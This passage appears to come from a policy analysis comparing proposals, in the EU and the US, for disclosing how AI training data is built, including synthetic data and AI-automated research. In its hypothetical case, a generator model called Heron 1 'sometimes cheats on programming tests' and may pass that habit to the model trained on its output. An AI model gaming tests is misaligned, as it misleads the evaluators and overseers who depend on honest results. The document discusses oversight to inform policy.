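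Annex XI doesn't mention synthetic data by name, but developers that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice fill in a documentation form that does. They describe the models and methods they used to generate synthetic data, so the AI Office can learn training details that a company wouldn't publish. But if a developer gives one total for human and synthetic text, the office still has to ask for the synthetic share.

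Keeping the documents confidential removes most of the trade-secret objection, but the publishers and researchers who wanted the information can't see them. The AI Office sees them only if it asks. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep them unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The digital rights group CDT (2024) warns that people often confuse documentation with transparency. It adds that good records help a company's own engineers and compliance staff even if no regulator reads them.

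American regulators have used a similar approach case by case. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered OpenAI to document all its training-data sources, according to ODI, a British group that works on data policy. A bill called the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make this routine (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The FTC would decide what developers of high-impact models must tell the agency and what they must tell the public. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that would also have the FTC enforce disclosure.

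Shen and colleagues doubt that US privacy and consumer agencies have the expertise to investigate misleading data disclosures. A confidential filing is of little use if nobody at the agency can tell a plausible account of data filtering from a false one.

### Answers on request

No law that Shen and colleagues examined gives people membership access. Japan's code comes closest, but it isn't binding, and Google has refused requests for such access.

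The simplest version would cover only web addresses. A developer that collected 3 billion pages could store a 16-byte fingerprint of each address in 48 gigabytes and check a request almost instantly. This would miss copies of an article on other sites, so publishers would also want to search the text itself. Text search is possible for large datasets, as the tool for searching OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens shows.

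A rival could use such a service to map a developer's sources by asking about millions of pages. Limiting requests to people who can show they own a work or a site would prevent most of this. Privacy requests are harder because many people share a name, so the developer would need enough personal details to identify the right one.

Someone also has to check that the answers are honest. Suppose the AI Office drew 100 documents at random from a developer's data and had each document's owner ask the developer whether it was in the data. If the developer wrongly answered "no" 5% of the time, the office would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of catching at least one false answer. This check works only if the developer lets the office draw from all its data.

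A developer's truthful answer that the novelist's book is not in the training data is less informative if the data includes a generator model's rewrite of it. Shen and colleagues want researchers to develop definitions of "in the training data" that still apply when a text has been paraphrased or translated. Until those definitions exist, a developer would have to search the seed data and, where it can, the generator's own training data.

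### A central register

Shen and colleagues recommend a common format for disclosures and a single website where every company submits them. They credit the AI Office with adopting this approach, but the EU has only the common format.

A register would make it much easier to show that a developer had failed to file a summary, because without one outsiders can't easily distinguish a missing summary from one they haven't found. California's privacy agency has brought cases against data brokers for not joining the state's broker registry. The state's earlier privacy disclosures, which had no standard form, were described in a 2021 headline as "functionally useless".

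A register could also keep old versions of summaries and give each model a permanent number, so that a developer could identify exactly which models generated its synthetic data. It would cost little, and the AI Act already provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems. But it would only make the vague answers developers publish now, such as OpenAI's list of website categories, easier to find, not more informative.

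### Records of generator models and seed data

MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024) describes how information about data's origins and permitted uses gets lost as people combine datasets. MIT Sloan describes a partial remedy, the Data Provenance Initiative, whose researchers trace datasets to their origins. Their tool summarises a dataset's creators, sources, licences and allowed uses. Outsiders can't trace synthetic data that a company keeps private, so the company has to record the data's history.

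A useful public record could have a short entry for each large synthetic dataset, giving:

- the exact version of the generator model
- whether it rewrote text, wrote something new or graded answers
- the kind of seed data
- the number of tokens
- whether the generator and the new model share starting weights

In *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel*, a statement to a US advisory committee, Hugging Face proposed a similar level of detail for data in general, with developers saying which sources went into which dataset. The company conceded that this disclosure wouldn't make developers fully accountable but argued that other rules depend on it.

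The trade-secret objection is weaker for these facts than for prompts and filtering rules. Shen and colleagues class prompts as partial access to the data, a level above description, so a law could reasonably limit their disclosure to the regulator.

Shen and colleagues think disclosure may discourage developers from training on a rival's output when the rival's terms forbid it, though developers that do so anyway would have reason to lie. The rule would work best on companies that mainly use their own models or openly licensed ones.

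### Reasons for choosing data

A complete list of datasets and generators wouldn't explain why a developer chose them. Orr argues that people need those reasons to contest a decision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, for example, but nobody outside the companies knows how they decide which pages to crawl first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A list of the top 10% of domains would show the result but not whether anyone had intended it.

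Orr also criticises documentation that people write afterwards, because it turns a messy series of choices into a tidy story. In an earlier interview study, Orr (2024) found that datasets reflect their creators' personal judgements and the compromises they made within their organisations.

There are precedents for asking about reasons. A briefing for the Virginia General Assembly notes that datasheets include a dataset's "motivation" and data statements include a "curation rationale". AB 2013 requires developers to say how their datasets further the system's purpose, but they can omit the purpose of synthetic data. Annex XI goes further by requiring developers to document their main design choices in training and the reasons for them, though this documentation isn't public.

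Developers can easily invent reasons, however. A developer could satisfy a loosely written rule by saying "We selected high-quality and diverse data," which doesn't explain the choice. A US law that required opinions about data would also be easier to challenge as compelled speech than one that required facts. Regulators could avoid some of these problems by requesting records from the time of the decision, such as the results of trial runs that compared two data mixes. Those records also show which options the developer rejected. They are valuable to competitors, so they suit a confidential filing better than a public one.

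### AI's role in building new models

A different proposal would have companies disclose how much of their research AI does. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 26 October that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to give the US government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported that the White House had recently set up a task force on advanced AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

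ARI had set out a detailed version in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It would cover only developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change. The proposal is based on the reporting system for companies listed on US stock exchanges.

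The reports would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work. Developers would also report how much of that work people review and whether reviewers have enough time and information to step in. If a model wrote a million training examples and staff read 500 of them, the review rate would be 0.05%, a kind of figure that no training-data summary gives.

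ARI singles out automated research for three reasons. It could speed up every other danger, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, and the companies that now hold the evidence on whether AI can rapidly improve itself prefer to keep it private. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also notes that companies often use new models for research before releasing them, while an EU summary isn't due until release.

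The public would see only summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual government report that combines the companies' figures. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but never solely for what they truthfully report.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 stock-market filings about AI and found about two thirds overwhelmingly positive, which gives some reason for caution about company disclosures. ARI's fixed measures would leave companies less room to report selectively. They would still miss some important uses of AI, because a model can write a small but influential dataset with very little computing power.

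ARI doesn't treat these filings as a replacement for data disclosure. It also supports the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.

### What each option would show about one model

Suppose a company sells a model called Heron 2 in the EU. It trained Heron 2 on 6 trillion tokens of human text and 4 trillion written by Heron 1, an earlier model that it never released. Both models started from the same weights.

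Heron 1 was trained on a newspaper's archive before the newspaper opted out. The company excluded the newspaper from Heron 2's crawl but had Heron 1 rewrite the old archive as questions and answers. Heron 1 was also trained on customer-support chats, and some of the dialogues it wrote for Heron 2 repeat real customers' addresses. Heron 1 sometimes cheats on programming tests, and it wrote many of Heron 2's coding examples.

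| Disclosure | Newspaper | Privacy regulator | Independent safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current EU summary | An unreleased model wrote some data; perhaps that it learned from news sites | Perhaps that the unreleased model learned from customer chats | An unreleased model wrote some data |
| Confidential documentation | Nothing, unless the AI Office acts on a complaint | Nothing, unless the AI Office shares it | Nothing, unless the AI Office hires the evaluator |
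| Answers on request | "No" for Heron 2's crawl; "yes" if the search includes seed data | Whether a complainant's chats were in the data searched | Whether a test question was in the data, unless a model had reworded it |
| Central register | Where to find Heron 2's summary, but no entry for Heron 1 | The same | The same |
| Generator and seed record | Heron 1 rewrote news articles | Heron 1 wrote customer dialogues, and from what kind of seed | Heron 1 wrote coding examples and shares Heron 2's starting weights |
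| Reasons for choosing data | Why the company reused the archive after the opt-out | Why it replaced real chats with generated ones | Why it chose Heron 1 to write code |
| ARI's filings | Nothing | Nothing | At most, a public summary of how people oversaw Heron 1's work |

The newspaper would learn the most from having both a generator record and the right to ask about seed data. Either alone could leave it uncertain, because the record might list only "news articles" and a search limited to Heron 2's crawl would correctly find nothing.

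From the generator record, the safety evaluator would learn that Heron 1 could have passed on its habits to Heron 2, but not that Heron 1 cheats. To find that out, someone would have to test Heron 1, and none of these disclosures gives outsiders access to an unreleased model. The record could still give the evaluator a reason to test Heron 2 for cheating.

Once the privacy regulator knew about the dialogues, it could use its existing powers under EU data protection law to demand more information. Making the company compare every dialogue with its customer records would work better than asking for a random sample. If one dialogue in 10,000 contained a real address, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and the regulator would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance.
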